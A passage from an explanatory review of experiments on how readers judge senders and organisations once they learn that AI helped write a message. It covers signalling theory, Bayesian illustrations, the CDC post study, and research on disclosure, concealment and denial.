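The kind of message may matter less for companies than for friends, however. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* describes an experiment about a fictional chocolate maker whose products had made people ill after an employee tampered with them. Participants read a release that apologised, expressed sympathy or just gave information. They were told that either a human or an AI had written it, though one of the researchers had written all the releases. Participants found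 the message more credible and the company more trustworthy when the release was attributed to a human. The three approaches did not differ, however, and participants found the "human" releases no more sympathetic than the "AI" ones. If readers don't expect personal feeling from a press office, learning that an AI wrote its release may not make the release seem less sympathetic.

Customer service falls somewhere between the two. *When customers know it's AI* compared identical replies from a food delivery service to routine and emotionally charged complaints. AI replies seemed competent when little emotion was involved, but their human-like language provoked a negative reaction when emotions were strong, especially once customers knew an AI had written them.

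### Managers' emails with light and heavy help

Most people who use AI for a work email use it for only part of the work, so the amount of help matters in practice. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test of this by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, who study business communication. They divided 1,158 full-time US professionals among eight scenarios involving an email that congratulated a team on reaching its goals. Participants imagined the email as either their own or their supervisor's, with AI help ranging from light editing to writing most of it from a short prompt.

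*Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, from the University of Florida, reports that participants judged a supervisor less favorably when AI had helped heavily with the supervisor's email. After light AI editing, 93% agreed that the supervisor was the author, compared with 25% after heavy help when participants had not seen the prompt. The share who considered the supervisor sincere fell from 83% after light help to between 40% and 52% after heavy help, and the share who called the email professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Yet participants rated the heavily assisted emails as no less effective, and sometimes as slightly more so.

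Even the lightest scenario included some AI, so these figures don't show whether light help lowers readers' opinion of a manager compared with writing alone. Sahebi and colleagues' results for a work email partly answer this. Readers rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.38 when AI had helped him refine his thoughts and 5.53 when he had written alone, a difference well within chance. For a social media post, the same help lowered his rating by about 0.8 points, from 5.59 to 4.80. Readers may see a polished email as ordinary professional care but expect a post to be in someone's own voice.

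Participants in the managers' study rated their own AI-assisted emails about the same whatever the level of help, but took a worse view of a supervisor as the help increased. Some called a heavily assisted congratulation lazy or dishonest, or doubted the leadership ability of a manager who needs AI for such a simple email. Cardon told Dolan that the "intensity of feelings" was the biggest surprise. But most participants said they were comfortable with a supervisor writing this email with AI, even with heavy help, so people can apparently accept the practice and still think less of a particular person for it.

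People's predictions of their own reactions show a similar mismatch. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how a disclosure of AI help would affect their view of a text. The average answer was 4.17 on a scale where 4 means no change. That prediction was about right for light help with a work email, but wrong for the social media post. It was further off when AI did all the writing, which the question did not cover.

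Coman and Cardon found more favourable views of AI at work in an earlier survey, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*. They showed AI-generated messages to 887 working adults, disclosing the AI to some of them, and participants viewed the messages favourably in all conditions. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate opinion of the text from opinion of the sender. Readers can find a message professional and effective without thinking well of the manager who sent it. Sahebi and colleagues note that even in the earlier survey, disclosed messages scored lower for sincerity and caring.

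### Supportive messages

In the Japanese study, one reader learned that AI had written 30% of the encouraging letter to a friend in hospital. The reader said they didn't need a long letter and just wanted a few words in the sender's own voice. Researchers have tested supportive messages mostly outside friendships. Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI could help people feel heard, but that labelling the response as AI weakened the effect.

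Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants in several countries. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants described their own emotional experience and received an AI-generated response. Half believed another participant had written it. They found the response more empathic, although the responses in the two groups did not differ in content, quality or timing.

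The size of this gap depended on what the response offered. When Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to show that it understood what the person felt, participants gave almost the same ratings whether they thought a human or an AI wrote the response. When the response shared the person's feelings or expressed concern, participants rated it higher if they thought a human wrote it. Many participants chose to wait for a human response when they could have had an AI one immediately.

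The messages in these experiments had no human sender, so the results do not show how much a reader's opinion of a friend drops when they learn that the friend used AI to write a letter. They do suggest that expressions of sympathy such as "I feel for you" lose the most value, because they depend on who feels the sympathy. An accurate description of what the reader is going through may keep its value.

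Crisis counselling is a more realistic test, since counsellors increasingly use AI tools to help them reply and clients sometimes suspect it. *Are you an AI?* (2026) finds that counsellors who acknowledged a client's doubts and offered reassurance had much better outcomes than those who avoided the question. This is a correlation, and skilled counsellors may both handle the question well and help clients more in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that suspicion need not ruin a supportive conversation if the counsellor addresses it.

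In some close relationships, people can think better of a sender for using AI. A few participants interviewed in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) found it insincere or perfunctory when another person used AI to manage a relationship, but most saw it as a sign of effort. One participant, Kelly, discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to communicate with her, and was moved almost to tears because her mother was "working so hard to get closer to me".

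The interviewees may be unusually tolerant, because all of them had asked AI for advice about communication themselves. Kelly's mother also used AI quite differently from Alex, who sent a chatbot's thanks unchanged. She asked it how to talk to her daughter, which took time and thought and showed that she wanted the conversation to go well. Someone who learns only that "AI was involved" can't tell which kind of use it was, and may assume the worse one.

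## Why a machine-written message says less about its sender

Alex's thank-you email has the same 230 words before and after the reader learns that Alex used a chatbot. If the reader then thinks less of Alex, they must be treating the words as weaker evidence about Alex now, or the use of a chatbot as evidence in itself.

One explanation is that the feelings in a good letter are believable because writing it takes time and thought, and a chatbot saves the sender both. Another is that almost anyone could send a warm machine-written letter, so readers learn little from it about the sender. A third possibility is that people simply dislike AI and mark down anyone who uses it. These explanations lead to different predictions about unkind messages, and researchers have begun to use such messages to test them.

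### Effort as proof

Zhu and Molnar explain the loss with signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to work out when a signal is believable even though the sender could gain by lying. The economist Michael Spence's classic example, from 1973, is education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will think a degree is worth the effort, so employers can learn something about applicants' ability from whether they have one.

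The same reasoning applies to a thank-you letter. Suppose a caring friend would happily spend half an hour on one, while an indifferent friend would spend at most five minutes to be polite. If a good letter takes twenty minutes, only the caring friend will send it, and the recipient can infer that the sender cares. If a chatbot produces an equally good letter in one minute, both friends will send it. The caring friend cares as much as before, but the recipient can no longer tell the two apart by their letters.

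Recipients can rarely settle the matter from the text itself, and even a perfect detector could not measure the thought behind the prompt.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) extends the argument beyond feelings with the idea of a "mental proof", an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind, such as what they know or intend. People need such proofs most when they have little reason to trust each other, as in hiring or dating. An apology that names exactly what went wrong can be a mental proof, since it is hard to write without having thought about the other person's side. But a chatbot can write one from a short description of the events. By making thinking easier, AI can therefore weaken these proofs and make it harder for people to cooperate.

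Some evidence suggests that effort matters in this way. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports six studies from the University of Kent with nearly 4,000 UK participants. Participants judged people who handed tasks to AI more negatively than people who did the work themselves, and were harshest about love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Effort would explain why these tasks stand out, because much of the value of a wedding vow is that someone sat down and thought about it. A general dislike of AI would not explain the difference. Readers might also have a rule that AI doesn't belong in such messages, which is close to the loss of legitimacy that Schilke and Reimann propose, but that rule may exist because people want the effort.

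Audiences probably judge a sender's effort by more than the time saved. VICE's *Your Friends Will Hate You If You Use AI to Write Texts* describes an experiment at Ohio State University in which 208 adults wrote to a fictional good friend, Taylor, about needing support, a conflict with a colleague or an upcoming birthday. They thought much less of Taylor if an AI tool had edited the reply than if Taylor had written it alone. Having AI edit a short reply saves very little work, so participants may have cared more about whether Taylor was willing to do the work, or they may have suspected that the AI did more than edit.

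### Measuring how much a message reveals

Khadpe and colleagues begin their paper with a colleague who thanks the cleaning staff every day without prompting and a manager who thanks his staff only when human resources reminds him. We think the colleague is warmer, even if both use the same words, because a cold manager would also say thank you after a reminder. On this view, an AI label weakens a thank-you message in much the same way.

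They call this property signal diagnosticity, meaning how strongly a message counts as evidence that its sender has one trait and not the opposite one. To measure it, they use a formula that the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston published in 1987:

signal validity for warmth = *L*(warm) ÷ [*L*(warm) + *L*(cold)]

Here *L*(warm) is how likely a reader thinks a warm person would be to send the message, and *L*(cold) is the same for a cold person. A score of 0.5 means the reader thinks both are equally likely to send it, so the message reveals nothing about the sender's warmth. Higher scores suggest a warm sender and lower ones a cold sender. If a reader rates *L*(warm) at 9 and *L*(cold) at 3, the score is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

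In their first study, 119 Americans imagined the criticised neighbourhood event and read John's message, which either apologised or blamed them. For about half, the message ended with the line about AI help. All participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did.

Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39, but with it, both scored 0.50. The label apparently made the messages useless for judging whether John was warm or cold.

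The label lowered the apology's score and raised the blame's, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant. A general dislike of AI doesn't easily explain this. If readers thought that using AI was itself a sign of coldness, the label should have lowered both scores.

The rise for the blame message is much less certain than the fall for the apology. It is about twice its standard error, which is borderline on its own and not significant (*p* = 0.21) after a correction for comparing all four groups. The blame message also started close to 0.5, so there was little effect for the label to remove. Telling a friend that an event went badly because of them is not very cold, and a crueller message would have been a better test.

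The score also can't show which of the two ratings changed. Khadpe and colleagues think that people expect genuinely warm senders to find warm words easily, so a warm person seems less likely to need AI for an apology. Signalling theory instead suggests that a cold person becomes more likely to send one, because the apology now takes less effort. In the example, the score would be 0.50 whether the ratings of 9 and 3 became 3 and 3 or 9 and 9. Both explanations therefore fit the same result, and signalling theory may be one reason why a message becomes less diagnostic.

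### What the scores imply for an opinion of a friend

Readers usually have some opinion of the sender before the message arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines that opinion with the signal-validity score. If *p* is the reader's earlier probability that the sender is warm, and *s* is the score, then:

*P*(warm, given the message) = *p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)]

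Suppose a reader thinks a new acquaintance is equally likely to be warm or cold. An apology with a score of 0.75 raises the probability of warmth from 50% to 75%. When the reader learns that AI wrote the apology, its score drops to 0.50, so it is no longer evidence either way and the probability returns to 50%.

If the reader already thinks a friend is 80% likely to be warm, the message raises that estimate to about 92%. The calculation is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for a warm friend and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for a cold one, and dividing 0.60 by the total of 0.65 gives the 92%. Learning that AI wrote the message lowers the estimate back to 80%, a loss of about 12 points. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points, and for a blaming message with a score of 0.39.

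| Probability of warmth before the message | After an apology | Change on learning of the AI | After blame | Change on learning of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | −23 points | 14% | +6 points |
| 50% | 75% | −25 points | 39% | +11 points |
| 80% | 92% | −12 points | 72% | +8 points |
| 95% | 98% | −3 points | 92% | +3 points |

The loss is small when the reader already knows the sender well, because one apology adds little to years of evidence. It is largest when the reader has no firm opinion of the sender. This fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's argument that AI does the most harm where trust is low. It also suggests that a job applicant or a new colleague has more to lose than an old friend, at least if the reader reassesses only the message.

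These figures are only illustrative. A rating from 1 to 9 is not a probability, and the score based on it always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The calculation also assumes that readers who learn late that the apology was machine-written can completely undo its effect on them. Participants in this study saw the label together with the message, so they never had to do this.

### Thanks and apologies, brags and blames

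The second study tested whether readers' opinions of John follow the same pattern. Khadpe and colleagues assigned 280 Americans to eight groups of 33 to 36. Each group read a message in which John thanked the participant, apologised, bragged about an event's success or blamed the participant for its failure, with or without the AI label. Participants rated his warmth on eight traits. The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that the label would lower John's warmth rating for thanks and apologies, but not for brags and blames.

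| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The results fit all of these predictions. The drops for thanks and apologies were highly significant, while the small rises for brags and blames were not significant (*p* = 0.40 and 0.57). John's rating could have fallen for brags and blames too, since 4.08 is about the middle of a seven-point scale.

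Readers therefore do not apply one fixed penalty to everyone who uses AI. With about 35 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.30 to +0.77 for brags and from −0.37 to +0.65 for blames. These intervals rule out a one-point fall like the one for apologies, but include both a small fall and a moderate rise. If the true effect for brags is as small as the measured one, the study would have needed nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

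The study gives good evidence that AI makes a kind message count for less, but only weak evidence that it makes an unkind one less damaging. Its conclusion that senders seem less cold when AI helps them write a message of blame goes beyond its results. It also used only one text for each kind of message, so some of the pattern may be specific to those texts.

An earlier study cited by Khadpe and colleagues gives the idea some independent support. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found that people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly when they knew AI had helped write the messages. They compared the AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. However, responsibility for one bad conversation is different from character, so a reader can blame the software for a clumsy sentence and still think the sender is unkind.

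### A penalty or a return to neutral?

Learning that an apology was machine-written could cancel its effect, returning readers to their earlier opinion of the sender. If readers also hold the use of AI against the sender, they will think worse of the sender than before the apology. Khadpe and colleagues favour the first outcome. They describe AI as a dampener of moral impressions and conclude that readers still believe the sender has the feeling but cannot tell how strong it is.

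Their ratings are consistent with pure dampening if readers' neutral rating of John was about 4.3 or 4.4 and the label pulled every rating towards it. The gap between the apology and the blame was 1.75 points without the label and 0.53 with it, and the gap between the thanks and the brag shrank from 1.51 to 0.45. In both pairs, about 30% of the difference remained with the label.

It is harder to say whether 4.3 is a believable starting opinion of a friend. People lose points on the warmth scale for being assertive or competitive, so even a likeable organiser of neighbourhood events might score near the middle. But if participants would have given John a 5 before reading anything, then all four labelled messages lowered his rating. Another group that rated John without reading a message from him would have settled this.

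The strongest evidence for a penalty comes from the words readers used. Those who knew about the chatbot described Alex as lazy and insincere, and Molnar also quotes "lack of effort" in the University of Michigan article. Readers who had merely lost a piece of evidence about Alex would have no reason to call Alex lazy. Even so, positive words slightly outnumbered negative ones in the group that knew, so the typical reader did not turn against Alex completely.

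John's readers were more charitable. Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 participants who saw a label why John had used AI, and sorted the answers into 145 reasons:

- He needed help finding the right words (73)
- The topic was sensitive (30)
- He was short of time (22)
- He was lazy (11)
- He didn't care about the participant (9)

Much of this difference probably comes from what readers learned about the AI's role. John's label said that AI had helped with "parts" of his message, and a sincere person can need help with wording. Alex had generated the whole email with AI and changed nothing. Nakano and colleagues found a similar contrast in Japan, where most complaints about laziness came from readers who had learned that AI wrote at least half of the text.

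Bayes' rule can include both effects if we treat the decision to use AI as a second piece of evidence. The apology's words may stop counting, but the reader has also learned that the sender chose to have a machine write them. Suppose the reader thinks an indifferent friend is twice as likely as a caring one to do this. For the friend who began at 80%, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for caring and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for indifferent, so the probability that the friend cares is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%. The reader's estimate rises from 80% to 92% after the apology, then falls to 67% after the reader learns that AI wrote it, so the friend would have done better to send nothing.

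The factor of two is invented, but it shows why one theory can produce both outcomes. If AI only polished the wording, caring and indifferent friends may seem about equally likely to have used it, so a reader's opinion of the sender returns to where it began. If AI wrote the whole message, an indifferent friend seems more likely to have used it. People can react very differently to "AI was involved" because each reader has to guess what the sender delegated.

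Even partial help seems to make a sender look less competent. The label also lowered John's competence rating, with no clear difference between the four kinds of message (*p* = 0.15). This makes sense, because someone who needs help finding the right words seems less skilled whether the words are an apology or a boast. Khadpe and colleagues' competence scale includes "hard working", so it also captures perceived laziness. Zhu and Molnar combined sincerity, intelligence and diligence into one impression, so part of the large fall for Alex may reflect judgments of competence rather than warmth.

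Readers also credit the machine, rather than the sender, with expertise. One participant in the study by Nakano and colleagues thought that "AI handled some of the more technical parts". Another, who had learned that AI contributed 30% of a text exploring a question, thought it better to use AI only to make the writing clearer. An expert-sounding report is good evidence of its sender's expertise only if a non-expert could not have produced it.

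### Why readers may doubt kindness more than hostility

As Khadpe and colleagues describe dampening, AI should make an insult less revealing, just as it does a thank-you. Newer research from the University of Michigan suggests that the two effects aren't equal. People doubt the authenticity of an AI-written message more readily when it is positive than when it is negative, according to a report for the Michigan radio station WEMU (Dunn, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, 3 December 2026).

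Signalling theory offers a natural explanation. People have a good reason to send thanks they don't feel, because it makes them look kind and keeps the relationship pleasant. The effort of writing used to put some of them off, and a chatbot removes that obstacle. But hardly anyone gains by sending hostility they don't feel, because an insult loses the sender goodwill whoever wrote it. The reader can therefore still take a machine-written insult as sincere.

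The Michigan finding therefore favours the effort explanation, or at least a version that includes the sender's motives, over the idea that AI weakens every message equally. It also counts against a general distrust of AI text, which would make people doubt hostile messages just as much. Consistent with this, the label lowered the apology's signal validity by 0.25 and the blame's by only 0.11, though the apology's validity was higher to begin with.

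It challenges the assumption that AI help must bring every message close to 0.5, but it does not refute the diagnosticity approach itself, because the formula works with whatever likelihoods readers have in mind. If they think a warm person would never send an insult, even with a chatbot's help, an AI-written insult will score well below 0.5 and remain strong evidence of coldness.

Authenticity and warmth are also different judgments, so both sets of results can be right. A reader may accept that John really is angry and still think he used AI to put it more gently. Thirty of the 145 reasons participants gave for John's use of AI were of this kind, involving a sensitive topic or someone's emotions. Using AI could then make the blame seem a little more considerate but no less sincere. A thank-you message has no harshness to soften, so a reader has less reason to see the use of AI as thoughtful.

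## What concealment adds when the truth comes out late

As far as their readers knew, neither John nor Alex had hidden anything. Outside experiments, people who find out late usually learn both that a machine wrote the message and that the sender kept quiet about it. The use of a machine is evidence about the sender's effort and feelings, but the silence is evidence about the sender's honesty, so it could reduce trust in the sender even where nobody minds the AI.

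### The CDC's health posts

Long and colleagues measured this effect most clearly, in a December 2024 experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They used four real posts from the CDC's Instagram account, about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, AI had not made any of them. They chose posts the CDC had already judged good enough to publish so that any difference between groups would come from the disclosure and not from the quality of the text.

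Two of the five groups saw posts labelled up front, one as "generated by AI" and the other as "edited by AI". The wording made no significant difference, so the two groups can be treated as one. Of the other three, one saw no mention of AI, one saw a badge and caption denying its use, and one saw unlabelled posts followed by news reports that the CDC had concealed its use of AI.

Participants rated each post, answered two multiple-choice questions about its content, and could click a link for more information. They rated the CDC at the end.

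| Average rating (1 to 7) | No disclosure | Up-front label | Late disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts | 6.19 | 6.01 | Rated before the news |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC | 5.62 | 5.61 | 5.11 |

The up-front label lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points (*d* of about 0.2) and left trust in the CDC unchanged. Finding out late lowered trust in the CDC by 0.51 points (*d* of about 0.36), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. For the up-front label, the interval for trust in the CDC runs from a loss of about 0.17 points to a gain of about 0.15. Even a 0.17-point loss would be much smaller than the loss from finding out late.

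Long and colleagues also report that disclosure overall lowered the CDC's perceived trustworthiness by 0.18 points, which they count as support for one of their hypotheses. That figure is the average across all three groups that were told about AI. Trustworthiness fell by 0.51 in the group told late and by 0.01 in each of the other two, so almost all of the drop comes from the late group. For the CDC's perceived expertise, they give only the combined drop of 0.19. That drop may also come from the late group, or the up-front labels may have made the CDC look a little less expert.

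Participants who saw the up-front label rated the CDC's transparency only 0.11 points higher than those who heard nothing about AI, a difference within chance. The late group rated its transparency lower than the up-front group did. Long and colleagues report the test of that difference but not its size. If the margin of error was similar to the one for trustworthiness, the gap was about 0.3 points, which would put the late group less than 0.2 points below the participants who heard nothing. That would be a surprisingly small loss of transparency for an agency that, according to the news, had just hidden something, and much smaller than the loss of trustworthiness.

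### Did readers learn 17% less?

Long and colleagues misread the statistics when they write that participants who saw an up-front AI label knew 17% less of the posts' content. A loss that large would be a serious drawback of openness for a public health agency.

The 17% figure comes from a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a participant answers a question correctly. The coefficient for the up-front label is −0.19, and *e* to the power of −0.19 is about 0.83, so the label lowered the odds of a right answer by about 17%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When most answers are correct, a 17% drop in the odds means a much smaller percentage drop in the chance of being right.

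Participants answered 6.32 of the eight questions correctly on average, or 79%. The calculation from there is:

- Odds without the label: 0.79 ÷ 0.21 = 3.76
- Odds with the label: 3.76 × 0.83 = 3.1
- Share of right answers with the label: 3.1 ÷ 4.1 = 76%

The label lowered the average score by about three percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight. In the regression, the baseline for a typical participant answering a typical question is higher than that average, at 88%, and the label lowers it to 86%. A real loss of 17% would have taken the average score from 6.3 to 5.2, a drop of a full standard deviation and one of the largest effects in this literature.

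The small loss of learning is still probably real (*p* = 0.01). The badge probably didn't distract people, because participants who saw an equally prominent badge denying AI use learned as much as those who saw no badge. Perhaps people read a little less carefully when they think a machine wrote the text. The label made no difference to how often they clicked for more information, although few clicked at all. The late group had answered every question before hearing about the AI, so the news could not have affected what they learned from the posts.

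### News stories

Long and colleagues conclude that communicators face a trade-off, because disclosing that a message is machine-written hurts how people judge the message, while concealing it hurts how they judge the sender. Finding out late may also hurt how people judge the message, but the study's ratings couldn't show this because participants rated the posts before they were told.

In Long's experiment with news stories, late disclosure of concealed AI use significantly lowered the credibility of both the content and the source. Up-front bylines crediting an AI, either alone or with a human, made no significant difference to credibility, readability or usefulness compared with a human byline. Long concludes that transparency shapes audience reactions more than the use of AI does.

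If this holds up, an exposed sender loses on both counts, and the supposed advantage of silence lasts only until someone finds out. But Long describes the results as preliminary, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. The study also had only 997 participants, while the CDC study had 1,500 people who each rated four posts. A 0.18-point loss from an up-front byline could easily have gone undetected, so the two experiments don't necessarily disagree about labels.

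### Admitting it and getting caught

Individuals seem to lose more trust than the CDC did when they are open about using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Their summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), reports that people who said they had used AI were trusted less throughout.

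*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. JT's trustworthiness in the experiment by Sahebi and colleagues fell by 26% when AI had written his whole email, and the CDC's fell by 9% after exposure. These percentages are a crude measure because they depend on where the rating scale starts, but they show that the damage to the CDC was modest by the standards of this research.

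Schilke and Reimann's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, from EGADE Business School, describes 13 experiments covering routine emails, application letters, analysis and design work. Trust fell whether disclosure of AI use was voluntary or compulsory. People may get some credit for disclosing voluntarily, but not enough to cancel the loss. Participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but being familiar with AI or using it often did not weaken the reaction.

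Schilke and Reimann also compared people who admitted using AI with people whom someone else had exposed, and found that trust was lowest after exposure. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". So people whose AI use stays hidden keep the most trust, and those who admit it keep less. Whether hiding AI use preserves more trust than admitting it therefore depends on how likely discovery is.

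This ordering differs from the CDC results in one respect, since the CDC lost no trust by labelling its posts. One reason may be that participants already had an opinion of the CDC from years of news and perhaps a pandemic, whereas they knew the professors and designers only from a short description. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge in later work that they study trust between people who have barely met. Readers' expectations may also differ, because few people imagine that a CDC official put much personal effort into an Instagram post about hearing loss, so a label does little to lower their trust.

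### Whether AI use seems legitimate

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust after admission in terms of legitimacy, the perception that someone's actions are appropriate for the setting. People expect human effort in writing and judgment. Someone who uses a machine without saying so still appears to follow that norm, but admitting it draws attention to the departure and makes the audience warier of relying on them.

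Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, propose that this judgment happens in steps. The audience first notices that using AI is not typical. That leads it to ask whether the person is committed to the job and whether the work is authentic, and doubts about either lower trust.

In a test of the proposed sequence, 94 Americans imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a *d* of 0.46 (*p* = 0.03). The trust measure included items such as giving the director a critical task without being able to monitor him. Ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity were also lower in the ChatGPT group, in a pattern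 consistent with the proposed sequence, and a replication produced the same results.

The result adds to the work of Khadpe and colleagues, in which an AI label did no detectable harm to a sender who blamed the reader. A dismissal is also an unkind message. Warm words lose value when a machine writes them, but the director's notice had no warmth to lose. Participants may have felt that he owed a dismissed worker his own time, whatever the notice said. Legitimacy explains this complaint about duty more easily than the idea that AI makes messages less revealing.

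The evidence for the three kinds of legitimacy is weaker than the evidence for the fall in trust. In a preliminary study, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The 76 who objected then explained how this might violate each kind of legitimacy, which the researchers had defined for them. Their answers partly repeat the questions, since people wrote about whether the practice was typical after the first definition mentioned "common practice", and about authenticity after the third mentioned being "sincere". Because the later experiment used random assignment, it shows that disclosure lowered each rating, but Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that it cannot show whether one rating caused the next.

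Much of this overlaps with signalling theory, because commitment is largely perceived effort and authenticity is close to sincerity. The two accounts differ in what they predict. If people judge senders more harshly because AI use is unusual, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, and Schilke and Reimann expect that it may. If they do so because a machine-written letter takes little effort, the loss should persist however many people send one. Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent AI users penalise others just as much is some evidence against the first prediction, although a person can use AI every day and still think the practice is unusual among others.

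### When late disclosure helped the seller

Before language-model chatbots existed, one field experiment seemed to show that companies should delay disclosure. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a machine cut purchases by about 80%. These customers were curt with the chatbot, ended calls early and found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script.

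The experiment varied when customers of the financial services company learned that they were dealing with a chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a summary by the journal's publisher, some learned at the start, some after the conversation, some only after they had bought something, and some never. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced the loss of sales and described it as a strategy for companies.

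This doesn't contradict the CDC results, because the two studies measured different things. Late disclosure doesn't undo what the audience did beforehand, whether that was making a purchase or, for the CDC's readers, learning about melanoma. Purchases made on the call don't show whether customers thought less of the company the next day or answered its next call. The company also told customers itself, so nobody caught it hiding anything. And because the chatbot made its own calls, customers had no human sender to feel let down by, unlike readers of a ghostwritten message.

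The 80% figure is also a poor guide to how people react today. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese freight-matching platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when a voice chatbot identified itself as a chatbot. The gap between 80% and 11% doesn't necessarily mean that people have grown more tolerant, because replying to an offer of work is a smaller step than buying a financial product, and the drivers wanted the work.

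### Delay, concealment and exposure

None of these experiments shows why the late news hurt the CDC. The 0.51-point fall reflects the combined effect of delay, concealment and exposure by the press. In a poster, Long and colleagues describe the participants as having heard that the CDC had been "caught".

Late discovery, concealment and exposure in a news report could each have lowered trust for different reasons. Readers who learn something late may feel foolish for having taken the posts at face value, even if nobody meant to mislead them. Concealment suggests that the CDC expected people to object and went ahead anyway. A news report implies that journalists thought the matter serious, and that the CDC would have carried on if nobody had noticed.

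The late and up-front groups differed in two other ways. Each label concerned a single post, while the news concerned a continuing practice, so some participants may have wondered what else the CDC produces with AI. A label on a post about strep throat is unlikely to prompt that question. The late group also read the news in the survey itself, immediately before rating the CDC, where it was hard to overlook. The labelled groups saw a small badge and a line in the caption, then answered several questions after each post. Some of the half-point gap may reflect how prominent and recent the information was.

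Schilke and Reimann's comparison has a similar ambiguity. Their experiments show that a person exposed by a colleague fares worse than one who owns up. But the exposed person has also kept quiet until then, so the difference could come from the silence, the colleague's involvement, or both.

Whether the damage comes from delay, exposure or concealment matters most to senders who have already sent the message. If it comes from delay, they gain little by owning up afterwards, because the recipient will be just as annoyed. If it comes from exposure, they would do better to tell the recipient before anyone else can. If it comes from concealment, an honest oversight should be forgivable, provided the recipient believes it was one.

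### Silence and denial

Concealment ranges from not mentioning the AI to denying its use when asked. By Bayes' rule, these should have different effects on trust. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a sender is honest. Many honest people don't mention AI because it doesn't occur to them, so suppose an honest sender stays silent half the time and a dishonest one 90% of the time. When the reader discovers the silence, the probability that the sender is honest falls to (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.58, or about 69%.

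Suppose the sender had said that no AI was involved. An honest sender might say this by mistake 5% of the time, through confusion about what counts as AI, and a dishonest one might say it 60% of the time. If the audience had put the probability of honesty at 80%, the weights are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for an honest sender and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a dishonest one, so the probability of honesty falls to 25%.

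All these numbers are invented, but in any such calculation, silence is weak evidence of dishonesty only as long as honest people are often silent. If disclosure became customary, so that an honest sender kept quiet just one time in ten, the same discovery would lower the reader's confidence in the sender's honesty from 80% to 31%. As AI use becomes normal, admitting it may therefore damage trust less, as Schilke and Reimann expect. Hiding it could damage trust more than it does now if disclosure becomes normal too, or less if AI becomes like the spellchecker, which people use without saying so and without readers feeling deceived when they find out.

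The best experimental test of denial is *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025), in which 401 Americans imagined taking out health insurance with a fictitious company that said it did, or did not, use AI. In the scenario, they fell ill some months later, and the company paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether it had used AI to calculate their coverage. The table shows their attitude to the company on a seven-point scale.

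| | Company had said it used AI | Company had said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It used AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla concentrate on the right-hand column, where the company that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points below the one that truthfully denied it (*d* = 0.97). But those companies differ in both honesty and AI use. Comparing the two companies that used AI isolates the effect of the lie. The company that denied using AI scored 0.37 points lower than the one that disclosed it (*d* ≈ 0.3), and participants felt more betrayed by the company that lied (5.51 against 5.06). Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test this pair directly, but the group sizes and standard deviations suggest that both differences would be statistically significant, the first only narrowly. Participants' intention to renew the policy hardly differed (1.95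 and 2.04).

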